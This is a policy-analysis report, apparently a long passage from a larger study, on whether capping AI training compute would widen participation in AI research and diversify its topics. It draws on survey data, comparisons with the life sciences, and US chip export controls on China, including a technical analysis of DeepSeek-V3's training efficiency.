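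A ceiling on each training run could help the group more, if it were low enough. The group would need four years to train the largest legal model under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but about two weeks, or somewhat longer in practice, under a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP. The company could still do thousands of runs that size a day, so it would have far more chances to find a better method.

The tenfold cut would matter more to mid-sized organisations. Khandelwal and colleagues mention a Swiss programme that planned to provide 10,000 H100s for all the country's universities. Colossus 2 has about 150 times that capacity now and would have about 15 times after the cut. A well-funded start-up or a national laboratory might then compete on some projects. The cut could well add participants, but few would come from ordinary university departments.

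### Freed chips, departing researchers and credit for small work

Companies that can't use all their chips might sell some or buy fewer, which could leave many more for other groups. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. One percent of that would give 25,000 groups the equivalent of eight H100s each.

A cap on training runs, or on the share of compute used for capabilities research, lets companies keep their chips and use them to serve customers. Only a cap on hardware would force them to sell some. Many universities would also struggle to use large clusters, since 41% of respondents to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey said their institution couldn't connect several machines for one job.

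Lower chip prices would help more directly. The University of Pittsburgh's research computing centre, CRCD (2026), spent roughly $4 million on storage and graphics chips and reported recent cost increases caused by supply problems. If weaker demand from large companies halved the price of chips, a group that could afford eight could buy 16. That could double the number of experiments it runs, though it would hardly catch up with the leaders. The benefit might not last, because chipmakers could cut production.

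Small groups could also benefit as customers, without owning more chips. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, companies would use more of their compute to serve customers. If this made AI models cheaper to use, a group without programmers could buy more help with its research, provided the rules didn't count that help as capabilities research.

Researchers might leave large companies if they could no longer run big experiments there. Their departure could matter more than cheaper chips, given how often survey respondents named talent. But most academics in CSET's survey did not cite compute as a major reason they might move to industry, so losing compute may not be enough to bring researchers back to universities. If researchers can replace compute, capped companies might hire more of them away from universities, though the conflicting estimates of σ leave this uncertain.

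Small-scale work could also get more credit. If no one can publish results from a much larger model, reviewers can't reasonably demand that a small group match them. But citations and awards are already much less concentrated than chips, so there may be less credit to redistribute than supporters of a limit expect. A limit also wouldn't change other standards of success. Allen and Taufer describe universities that judge staff partly by the grants they win, which favours people whose institutions can help them apply.

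### How a limit could shut people out

How much a licence burdens a small team depends on how much paperwork and waiting it requires regardless of a project's size. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that a typical project on large, general-purpose models had four contributors and lasted about five months, or about 3,200 hours of work if they were all full-time. An approval process that took 200 hours would use 6% of that labour, and a two-month wait for approval would make the project 40% longer. A large company could give the paperwork to specialists and run other experiments while it waited.

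Allen and Taufer describe the same problem with research grants. At universities with few administrators, researchers prepare budgets and handle compliance themselves, often alongside heavy teaching. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, even a group with eight H100s could need approval. A higher threshold, or a quick standard approval for small groups, would avoid most of this administrative work.

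Losing access to new open models would affect more academics. Between 70% and 80% of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents used their chips for fine-tuning, running models or training small ones, and 57% analysed models. Only 17% pretrained models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Much of this work starts from a model that a company has released. Besiroglu and colleagues cite BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. The number of NeurIPS papers studying it or its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

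Pilz and colleagues point out that releasing a model's parameters lets others use it without paying to train it. A company that could train only a few large models might guard them more closely, and regulators worried about misuse might forbid their release. But existing open models would remain available, and under a long limit they would go out of date more slowly, giving academics longer to study each one. The overall effect probably depends more on the rules about releasing models than on the compute limit.

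A limit could also reduce investment in AI, including the money and equipment that companies share with universities. Most of the growth in companies' conference papers after 2012 came from work with universities, so academics would lose some partners. The top 50 universities would probably lose the most, because they had gained most of those partnerships. That could narrow the gap between universities while reducing total research, which would look like an improvement if we measured only inequality.

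### Capping the leaders or supplying everyone else

The ratio of Colossus 2's compute to that of a group with eight chips falls tenfold whether the group gets 72 more chips or Colossus 2 loses 90% of its capacity. But only the extra chips let the group run more experiments, ten times as many as before.

Giving 72 extra H100s to each of 800 groups would take 57,600 chips, equal to about 4% of Colossus 2. At roughly $30,000 per chip, the price used in Khandelwal and colleagues' study, they would cost about $1.7 billion, before electricity, buildings and staff. Sharing chips would cost less because groups don't all need them at the same time.

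Public programmes are much smaller. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in 2024 to give researchers compute, data and models. By September 2026, it had supported over 800 research projects. According to NSF, one company contributed a million H100-hours. That would run 114 H100s for a year, or Colossus 2 for 41 minutes. If NAIRR had divided those hours equally among 800 projects, each could have used eight H100s for about six and a half days.

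This can still be enough for useful work. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a project that tested AI on untying knots and found that it did worse as the knots became more complex. The researchers presented the results at NeurIPS.

NAIRR is becoming permanent. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) announced that NSF had awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. The centre will coordinate resources that come largely from others, including private companies, so a compute limit could hurt the programme if it led those companies to contribute less. The programme might instead receive more if companies had chips they weren't allowed to use for their own research.

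More computing power doesn't automatically reach new people. Between 2014 and 2023, according to Allen and Taufer, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. One NSF programme tries to reach others by approving small requests quickly, which suits a first project. Training and technical help would also matter, given the Georgetown survey's findings about talent.

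### What data would show that participation had widened

The share of papers from academics would be a misleading measure under a limit, because it can rise without anyone new taking part. Suppose academic-only teams write 64 of every 100 papers, and teams with industry authors write the other 36. If a limit makes companies more secretive and the second group publishes only 18, the academic share rises from 64% to 78%.

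Better evidence would include:

- the number of different people and institutions publishing AI research, with a separate count of those doing so for the first time;
- their shares of accepted conference papers, dividing each paper among its authors as Ahmed and Wahed did;
- the hardware behind each project, including projects that researchers abandoned;
- the time that groups spend on licences and applications for compute.

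An analyst would need several years of these figures from before the limit, because the field is already growing. Topics that need little compute, such as learning theory, could serve as a comparison. If the number of newcomers increased equally in learning theory and in language-model training, the limit would probably not be the cause. The comparison would be imperfect, since people might move between topics.

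Public compute programmes could provide stronger evidence by following applicants who narrowly won compute and those who narrowly missed it, then comparing how many in each group were still doing AI research three years later. NAIRR's count of supported projects doesn't show how many would have gone ahead anyway. A survey should also include people who left the field or never managed to publish, whom the Georgetown researchers had little chance of reaching.

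## Measuring the diversity of research topics

To find out what newcomers to AI research work on and how diverse their topics are, an analyst has to sort papers into topics and decide what makes one mix more diverse than another. One detailed study found that AI research stopped becoming more diverse around 2017 but did not establish why. Studies of other sciences suggest that restricting a research input and widening access to it can have opposite effects.

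### Variety, balance and distance

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos divide diversity into three parts:

- variety, the number of topics;
- balance, how evenly papers are spread across them;
- disparity, how much the topics differ from one another.

Suppose two fields have each published ten papers on three topics. In field A, eight papers are about language models, one is about automated theorem proving and one is about evolutionary algorithms, which improve solutions by a process like natural selection. In field B, all ten papers are about fine-tuning language models, with four on one method and three on each of two others.

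For a simple index, pick a paper at random, put it back and pick again. The chance that the two picks have different topics is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares:

- field A: 1 − (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.34
- field B: 1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.66

Field B looks about twice as diverse as Field A, although B's three topics are nearly the same. The Rao-Stirling index corrects for this by weighting each pair of topics by the distance between them. If the distance is 0.9 between any two of A's topics and 0.2 between any two of B's, A scores 0.34 × 0.9 = 0.31 and B scores 0.66 × 0.2 = 0.13, which makes A the more diverse field on this index.

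A third measure, named after the economist Martin Weitzman, uses only the distances between topics. Field A's Weitzman score would stay the same even if its researchers published another million papers on language models.

Indices based on shares can also mislead when a field is growing. Suppose field A grows to 100 papers, with 90 on language models and five on each of the other topics. Its simple index falls from 0.34 to 0.19, even though researchers have written five times as many papers on each minority topic. The number of papers is therefore useful alongside the index for judging whether neglected ideas might die out.

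### Whether AI research has narrowed

Klinger and colleagues started with 1.84 million preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review) dated up to August 2020. They picked out the AI papers and used a topic model, a program that groups words by how they occur together, to find 750 topics in the abstracts. They discarded 193 of these, mostly because they were too generic. They calculated three measures of diversity, called balance, Rao-Stirling and Weitzman, each in three versions.

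Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. Weitzman diversity grew earlier and also levelled off in most versions. Because 60% of the AI papers dated from after 2018, the researchers repeated the analysis with 1,000 papers from each year. They also tried another topic model and a broader definition of AI. In general, diversity still rose in the mid-2010s and then stagnated, with a decline in some versions, so "narrowing" slightly overstates the result.

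In random samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, papers with at least one company author were less diverse than other papers on all nine measures. Companies concentrated more on language, vision, recommendation systems and advertising, while universities did relatively more work on health and on legal and ethical questions.

The difference was less clear when the researchers compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for how much each had published. Companies' research was significantly less diverse in only five of 18 versions of the analysis. Some of the organisations with the narrowest research were elite universities, including MIT and Stanford, although the estimates for each organisation were very uncertain.

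Companies accounted for only around 10% of participation in AI papers, so limiting their research would directly change a small part of the published field. The indirect effect could be larger, because papers with company authors received about twice as many citations as others, and 60% also had a university author. Klinger and colleagues suggest that companies may influence what academics study, but did not test whether academics change topics after working with a company.

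The study also can't include research that companies keep secret. If a limit made companies publish less, the public record would lose some of its narrowest work. AI research would then look more diverse even if nobody had changed topic.

Researchers have moved towards language models very quickly since 2020. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts five papers on large language models in 2022 and 447 in 2025 at ACL, a leading language-processing conference. Across the conferences it covers, language models overtook reinforcement learning as the most common topic in 2024. However, some of these papers may use language models to study old problems, such as translation.

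Other measurements show topics replacing one another, which can happen without a field becoming broader or narrower. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divides AI research into 150 topics, of which 45 were rising, 71 were stable and 34 were declining. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes a shift between 2020 and 2025 from model design towards safety, AI agents and systems that combine text with images or other inputs.

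### AI tools and the topics scientists choose

A compute limit could also affect research diversity by making AI tools cheaper for scientists, if companies shifted compute towards serving customers.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a narrower range of topics because it moved towards areas with plentiful data. Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so the tools may not have caused all the difference in output.

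*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI was more novel on average, although much depended on how scientists used it. Individual papers can be more novel even as fields become more alike. This would happen if biologists, chemists and astronomers each brought the same AI method into their field for the first time.

A change in writing style can also look like a change in topic. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much the terms in different papers overlapped. Topic diversity in physics and mathematics barely changed after 2022. Health and life sciences seemed to narrow substantially, but much of that decline disappeared after the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, because the papers had become similar partly in format. Computer science, by contrast, does seem to be concentrating on areas such as deep learning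 and generative AI.

### Whether compute was the cause

Compute could narrow a field if researchers gave up on alternatives they couldn't afford to test at a competitive scale, but the timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. Deep learning began to need much more compute after 2012, yet diversity rose for about five more years. Compute might have narrowed research only once costs became high enough, but the study has no compute data to test this.

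A shortage of compute can increase measured diversity. An academic who can't afford to train large neural networks may keep working on an older method, which adds variety to the field. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some diversity may reflect inertia or a lack of skills and infrastructure. A tight hardware cap could raise a diversity index in the same way, by preventing researchers from using the method they think is best.

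The success of deep learning is at least as plausible a cause. Once the method worked, companies invested in better hardware, software and data for it, which made it more attractive to other researchers. Klinger and colleagues discuss a model by Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology, even when society would benefit if some of them kept working on an alternative. A compute limit would not remove those incentives.

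The success of language models also seems to have contributed more than compute to the surge in papers about them after 2022. Few academics pretrain their own models, so a limit on new training runs would not affect most of this work.

Shared benchmarks can also narrow research, because they reward everyone for improving the same scores. A compute limit would change the size of the models being tested but might not change the benchmarks. The NanoGPT speedrun fixes the hardware, yet it has mostly produced small changes to one transformer.

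Funding adds to the pressure because governments want economic results, which gives them reason to support the methods that already look most promising. Klinger and colleagues list several policies that might preserve diversity, including funding for neglected areas, benchmarks that suit other methods, and enough compute for academics to work independently of companies. They also mention regulation that penalises the environmental harms of AI, which is more similar to a compute limit. They say there isn't yet enough evidence about causes to recommend any of these policies confidently.

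### When access changed in other sciences

In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money to study cell lines that already existed, but not to create or study new ones. They could still create and study new lines with private or state money.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 important stem-cell papers. For comparison, it did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that also became a major research area around 1998 but faced no such restriction. It then compared the change in American citations with the change in foreign citations in each area.

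American follow-on research on human embryonic stem cells was about 59% lower than expected in 2002–2003 and 29% lower in 2004–2007. By 2007, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while those at other institutions recovered only partly. Elite universities found it easier to raise private money. Harvard's stem-cell institute had received about $50 million from donors by 2006, and it kept its embryonic stem-cell research physically separate from federally funded work. The number of papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but was unaffected afterwards.

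These figures measure how much research built on existing discoveries, not how diverse that research was. Some scientists may have moved to animal cells or adult stem cells, which could have broadened research elsewhere. Furman and colleagues warn that their method is very poor at detecting moves into entirely new fields. The study is therefore better evidence that a restriction can disrupt a line of research than that it narrows science as a whole.

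Easier access to engineered mice had a more direct effect on diversity. DuPont held patents on Cre-lox, which lets scientists alter genes in chosen tissues, and OncoMouse, which makes mice prone to cancer. In the late 1990s, DuPont agreed with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to give academic researchers free licences. A non-profit laboratory would supply the mice.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) studied citations to more than 2,000 papers that each introduced an engineered mouse. The agreements covered the mice in about 10% of these papers. After the agreements, citations to those papers rose relative to the rest, and most of the increase came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the paper before. The citing papers appeared in a wider range of journals and used many more keywords that nobody had previously linked to that mouse.

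The last result is especially useful because research on a discovery usually becomes more repetitive over time. The American Economic Association's *Openness agreements led to a burst of novel research* shows that the rate of new keywords fell for most of the mouse papers, but Cre-lox and OncoMouse papers had a second burst of new keywords. Aghion, Murray and colleagues also found, in the published version of the study, that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

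The effect depended on which barrier researchers had faced. Cre-lox mice had been hard to obtain, and wider access led to more basic research. Scientists could already get OncoMouse animals but needed separate licences as they moved towards applications. For OncoMouse, applied research increased as well.

A third study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), examined what happened to research areas after a leading scientist died. It identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. It then compared 3,076 small subfields that had lost one of these scientists with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

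After a scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by other researchers rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the increase offset the decline. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. Papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the scientists had deliberately blocked outsiders. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on NIH funding panels, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure.

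The stem-cell restrictions are the closest of these cases to a compute limit, because they made an important research input harder to use. They applied to only one country, and researchers had several ways around them, so a worldwide compute cap could be more disruptive. The mouse agreements are more like releasing an AI model or giving academics chips. If a compute limit led companies to stop releasing models, smaller groups would lose access to new ones, roughly the reverse of what happened with the mouse agreements.

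The death of a leading scientist partly resembles a compute cap that applies only to leading companies, because outsiders keep all their own equipment. A universal cap could take some of it away. Unlike the dead scientist, however, a capped company would remain in the field, with its staff, existing models and records of past experiments. There is suggestive evidence from the life sciences that outsiders tended to enter a subfield less when the dead scientist's collaborators received a larger share of its funding. Capping the leaders might therefore make less room for new ideas than their complete departure would.

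### Distinguishing new work from new labels

Suppose a laboratory renames its work on model compression "frugal AI" after a compute cap begins. A keyword count would show a new topic, even though the research hasn't changed. Comparing references can help reveal this, because the renamed papers will probably still cite the same earlier work and use the same datasets.

Azoulay and colleagues used references in this way. After a leading scientist died, the number of papers by non-collaborators that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited earlier work from the subfield did not increase. The number of papers with recent combinations of keywords also rose by about 9%. Professional indexers had assigned the keywords, so authors couldn't make their work look new by choosing fashionable ones. AI researchers usually choose their own labels, so an analyst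 could instead ask experts to classify a sample of papers without telling them which were written after the cap.

The analyst can detect many small variants of one method by calculating diversity with both narrow and broad topics. Field B scores 0.66 when its three ways of fine-tuning count as separate topics, but zero when they count as one. Field A still scores 0.34 if each of its topics becomes a broad category. If diversity rises after a cap with narrow topics but not with broad ones, researchers are probably producing more variants of the same method.

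Topic models can also create a false increase. A model fitted mostly to recent papers may divide recent work into many fine topics and older work into a few broad ones. Using the same number of papers from each year, as Klinger and colleagues did in one of their checks, reduces this problem.

For papers about AI methods, the analyst could also use the originality classes that Jaffe and Sherburn applied to AI-run experiments. These would help because researchers could publish thousands more papers on efficient models after a cap that all only tune the same known method.

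Requiring every new paper to open a new topic would set the standard too high. The outsiders Azoulay and colleagues studied mostly worked on mainstream questions within their new subfields, but they brought in ideas from elsewhere and changed the direction of research without necessarily overturning earlier work.

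## Checking the predictions against US chip export controls on China

No government has imposed a worldwide compute limit, so nobody can test these predictions directly. The nearest case is China, where US export controls have restricted the supply of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the controls have lasted long enough for laboratories to change what they work on. But some restricted chips have still reached China, the rules have changed almost every year, and the rest of the world has been free to keep scaling. An analyst therefore has to separate the controls' effects from everything else that happened in Chinese AI.

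### What the United States restricted

The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These versions exchange data with other chips more slowly but do AI training calculations about as fast. The United States restricted them a year later, and Nvidia again designed weaker chips (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

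| Date | US rule | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the A100 and H100 | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Licences for the A800 and H800 | H20, a weaker chip suited to running models |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | H20 |
| Spring 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Chinese chips, and rented chips abroad |
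| August 2025 | Approval of H20 sales, with 15% of the proceeds for the US government | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | H200, if both governments agreed |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese companies | Smaller rentals, and Chinese chips |

None of these rules caps how much compute a Chinese company may own. For a year after the first rule, a company could legally buy as many H800s as Nvidia would sell it, so it lacked fast connections between chips more than it lacked compute.

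By 2026, the Chinese government was responsible for part of the shortage. CNAS (2026) calculated that the January rule could let in the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s, roughly twice what Chinese factories could make that year, but few arrived. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing approved the first deliveries in August but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval. Nvidia then stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). China wants to depend less on American technology, so its shortage in 2026 doesn't measure the effect of US policy alone.

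The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It extends the controls to data centres anywhere that rent out large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The threshold for rentals is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so a data centre can still rent out roughly 760 H100s without a licence. Those chips could have trained DeepSeek-V3, the best-known Chinese model of this period, in about five months.

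### DeepSeek's eleven-fold saving

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s. Meta reports 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released five months earlier. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat other open models and came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it seemed to do at least as well as Llama with about an eleventh of the GPU time.

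Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which helps explain the difference. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion.

- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

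V3 therefore needed about one-eleventh as many operations, which accounts for nearly the whole gap in hours. On these figures, DeepSeek's chips each averaged about 340 trillion operations a second during pretraining, only slightly more than the 330 trillion for Meta's.

V3 needs so few operations because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Its 671 billion parameters are split between many small sub-networks, called experts, and a shared part that every token uses. A router chooses only eight experts for each token. Routers tend to send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead changes the scores used to choose experts, lowering them for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones after every training step.

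American researchers had published large mixture-of-experts models years before the controls, so the method was not a product of the chip shortage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta chose an ordinary transformer over mixture-of-experts because it is more stable to train. The eleven-fold figure therefore compares DeepSeek with a company that had turned down a known way of saving compute. In a smaller comparison that Sanderson and colleagues cite, an earlier DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model matched the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 40% of the compute, a gain of only 2.5-fold.

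DeepSeek's second method saves memory. When a transformer generates text, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. A layer with 128 attention heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, would store 32,768 numbers per token. V3 instead stores one short compressed list and reconstructs the keys and values from it. A list of 550 numbers would take about a sixtieth of the memory. This makes serving customers on few chips much cheaper, but it explains little of the saving in training.

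V3 also does most of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. 8-bit numbers cover a small range, so one very large value can make the chip round many small ones badly. DeepSeek scales the numbers in small groups, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own group. Its engineers also found that the H800 kept too few digits when adding up long series of products, which caused errors of almost 2% in one test. To reduce these errors, they moved the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip at short intervals. In trials with two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

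Meta trained Llama with 16-bit numbers, yet its chips averaged almost the same speed as V3's, which used 8-bit arithmetic. This is likely because V3's experts are on different servers, so its chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating. To reduce this delay, DeepSeek wrote software that does both at once and sends each token to at most four servers. The 8-bit arithmetic and the scheduling probably did little more than make up for the extra communication that mixture-of-experts causes.

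A laboratory with H100s would have had a problem similar to the one this scheduling addresses, although the scheduling looks like the clearest response to the controls because the H800's weakness is communication. Nvidia had slowed the connections inside each server, but the tightest bottleneck that DeepSeek describes was between servers, where data moved at 50 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 inside them.

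The reported chip-hours also leave out most of the research. DeepSeek says they exclude earlier research and experiments, as does the $5.576 million cost it calculates from them at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Its cluster had 2,048 H800s, which can supply 17.9 million chip-hours a year, so the reported training used about 16% of one year's capacity. DeepSeek could have used several times as much compute to develop its methods as it used for the reported training.

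### How far behind Chinese laboratories are

DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o about seven months after GPT-4o's release. Chinese companies have kept up since. Moonshot followed Kimi K2 with Kimi K3, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites K3 and DeepSeek's models as a sign of how prominent Chinese open models have become. In October 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American lead in AI research at a few months.

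The gap in compute is much larger. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. These estimates are uncertain, partly because Chinese owners may hide their largest systems. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10% to 20% of Chinese capacity.

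The lead of a few months that Parrack reports is consistent with Chinese laboratories having 3.5 times less compute and algorithms about as good as those of the leading laboratories. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a laboratory with equally good algorithms and 3.5 times less compute would be between five and six months behind. If efficiency grows tenfold, it would be about four months behind. The lead can therefore be explained without assuming that scarcity gave Chinese laboratories better algorithms.

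That is still an achievement for laboratories with less compute for experiments. Parrack thinks having 3.5 times as much compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast, other things being equal. American algorithms should then pull ahead, unless Chinese researchers choose their experiments better or learn from American work.

### What else could explain it

Chinese laboratories had more American chips than one would expect from the list of rules. DeepSeek's parent company had reportedly built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. Others had time to stockpile chips because the United States often took months to prepare each new rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, terms set by China's competition authority in 2020 also required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its graphics chips.

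Restricted chips also kept reaching China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of these chips arrived there. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is around a million H100s, or two-thirds of Colossus 2. This second-hand estimate could be far off, but even a fifth of it would be 100 times the size of the cluster that trained V3. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) blames inefficient enforcement and a lack of resources.

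Renting was probably even easier. Before November 2026, Chinese companies rented restricted chips in foreign data centres, although the legality of some of those arrangements is disputed under the new rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls themselves gave officials no way to prevent such rentals. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, which suggests rented compute had become a large part of the supply.

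Distillation could also make a laboratory look more efficient than it is. DeepSeek used outputs from one of its own reasoning models to improve V3, a step that took only a small part of the reported training time. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had also trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. How much distillation helped V3 is unknown, and V3's reported chip-hours exclude those spent on any teacher model.

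Finally, AI was getting cheaper everywhere. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or roughly 19-fold a year. Training efficiency gains of threefold to tenfold a year would amount to between 1.6-fold and 2.6-fold over the five months between Llama 3.1 and V3. Adjusting for this trend reduces the eleven-fold gap to between fourfold and sevenfold, and Meta's cautious design explains a good deal of what remains.

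### Comparing Chinese research before and after

A single model can't show whether the controls changed research in general. Jin and colleagues compared Chinese and American activity more broadly, around four US policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the three main tightenings of the controls in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

The first measure was the number of forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a user can change. After these events, projects related to language models gained an extra 0.143 forks a week from Chinese users, or about one for every seven projects, compared with 0.012 from American users. The difference was largest around the events that directly restricted chips.

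However, the study guesses a user's country from the time of day. It counts activity in any hour up to 17 as Chinese and later activity as American. If the hours are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group also includes the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. DeepSeek also released V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 event, which would have encouraged people to fork Chinese projects regardless of US policy that month. The result shows that interest in open models grew around these dates, but it is weak evidence that the controls caused the growth or that the growth happened in China.

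Their second comparison bears more directly on efficiency. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints for work on six topics, such as compressing models, training with less compute, and running models on phones. After the 2022 controls, the number of these papers with Chinese authors rose relative to the number with American authors.

This could happen even if Chinese researchers had not changed their priorities, because the study compares numbers of papers, not shares. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 AI papers, of which 100 are about efficiency. A few years later, China publishes 2,000, with 200 about efficiency, and the United States publishes 1,500, with 150 about efficiency. China's lead in efficiency papers has grown from zero to 50, yet the share is still 10% in both countries. Jin and colleagues report that Chinese AI publications grew sharply relative to American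 ones, so overall growth could explain the result. Dividing each count by the country's total AI papers would largely settle whether priorities changed.

The effects of the controls are also hard to separate from those of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than two months after the first controls. ChatGPT changed AI research in both countries, and a comparison with the United States removes this effect only if it was equal in both. It may not have been, because Chinese companies started further behind and may have had more reason to work on small, cheap models even without the controls.

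*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a study of thirty semiconductor firms, in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents than others. Chip designers, like the machine makers who adapted British mills to Indian cotton, can profit by improving a substitute for the scarce input. But this evidence is about hardware and doesn't show whether AI laboratories found better algorithms.

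The November 2026 rule may allow a sharper test. Chinese laboratories have relied on rented foreign chips to different degrees, and data centres that already rent to them have until February 2027 to obtain a licence. If the laboratories that rented most then shift towards efficiency research while the others don't, ChatGPT and the general fall in costs could hardly explain the difference. An analyst would need to start collecting data now and account for a change that SemiAnalysis already expects, with companies training their models in China and running them abroad.

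### Efficiency, participation and methods

Chinese laboratories have certainly done more efficiency work since 2022, and the controls probably influenced some of it. Engineers who have H800s will write software for H800s, and a company with few chips to serve its customers has good reason to reduce the memory its models use. It is much less clear that efficiency takes up a larger share of Chinese research than it would have without the controls. DeepSeek says it aims for strong performance at low cost, which would appeal to a company with any number of chips.

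One argument that scarcity drives efficiency is that laboratories with plentiful chips can leave possible savings unused. Meta could choose the more stable design because it had 16,000 H100s to train it on. DeepSeek had an eighth as many chips, so the 30.84 million GPU-hours used to train Llama would have taken its cluster about 21 months, which is unreasonably long. A shortage can also push a company to finish difficult engineering that others keep postponing, such as 8-bit training, which DeepSeek says it was the first to validate on an extremely large model.

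DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has described the shortage mainly as an obstacle. In 2024 he said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" and that money never had been. Liang would benefit if the controls were lifted, but the technical evidence supports his complaint, because mixture-of-experts gives larger gains at larger scale. With Meta's chip-hours, DeepSeek could have put about 11 times as much compute into the same design. Josephson therefore expects the controls to slow Chinese laboratories without stopping them.

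Both accounts can be true. Scarcity may have pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency and still left it with a weaker model than it would otherwise have built. The rare-earth shortage likewise led to more invention but still caused a net loss.

There is less evidence on participation, because none of these studies measured how many new Chinese groups took up AI research. DeepSeek was a newcomer, but it had a rich parent company with thousands of chips. At the top of the field, the controls may have favoured large companies. The United States approved H200 sales to only ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a university would have struggled to compete with them for smuggled or rented chips.

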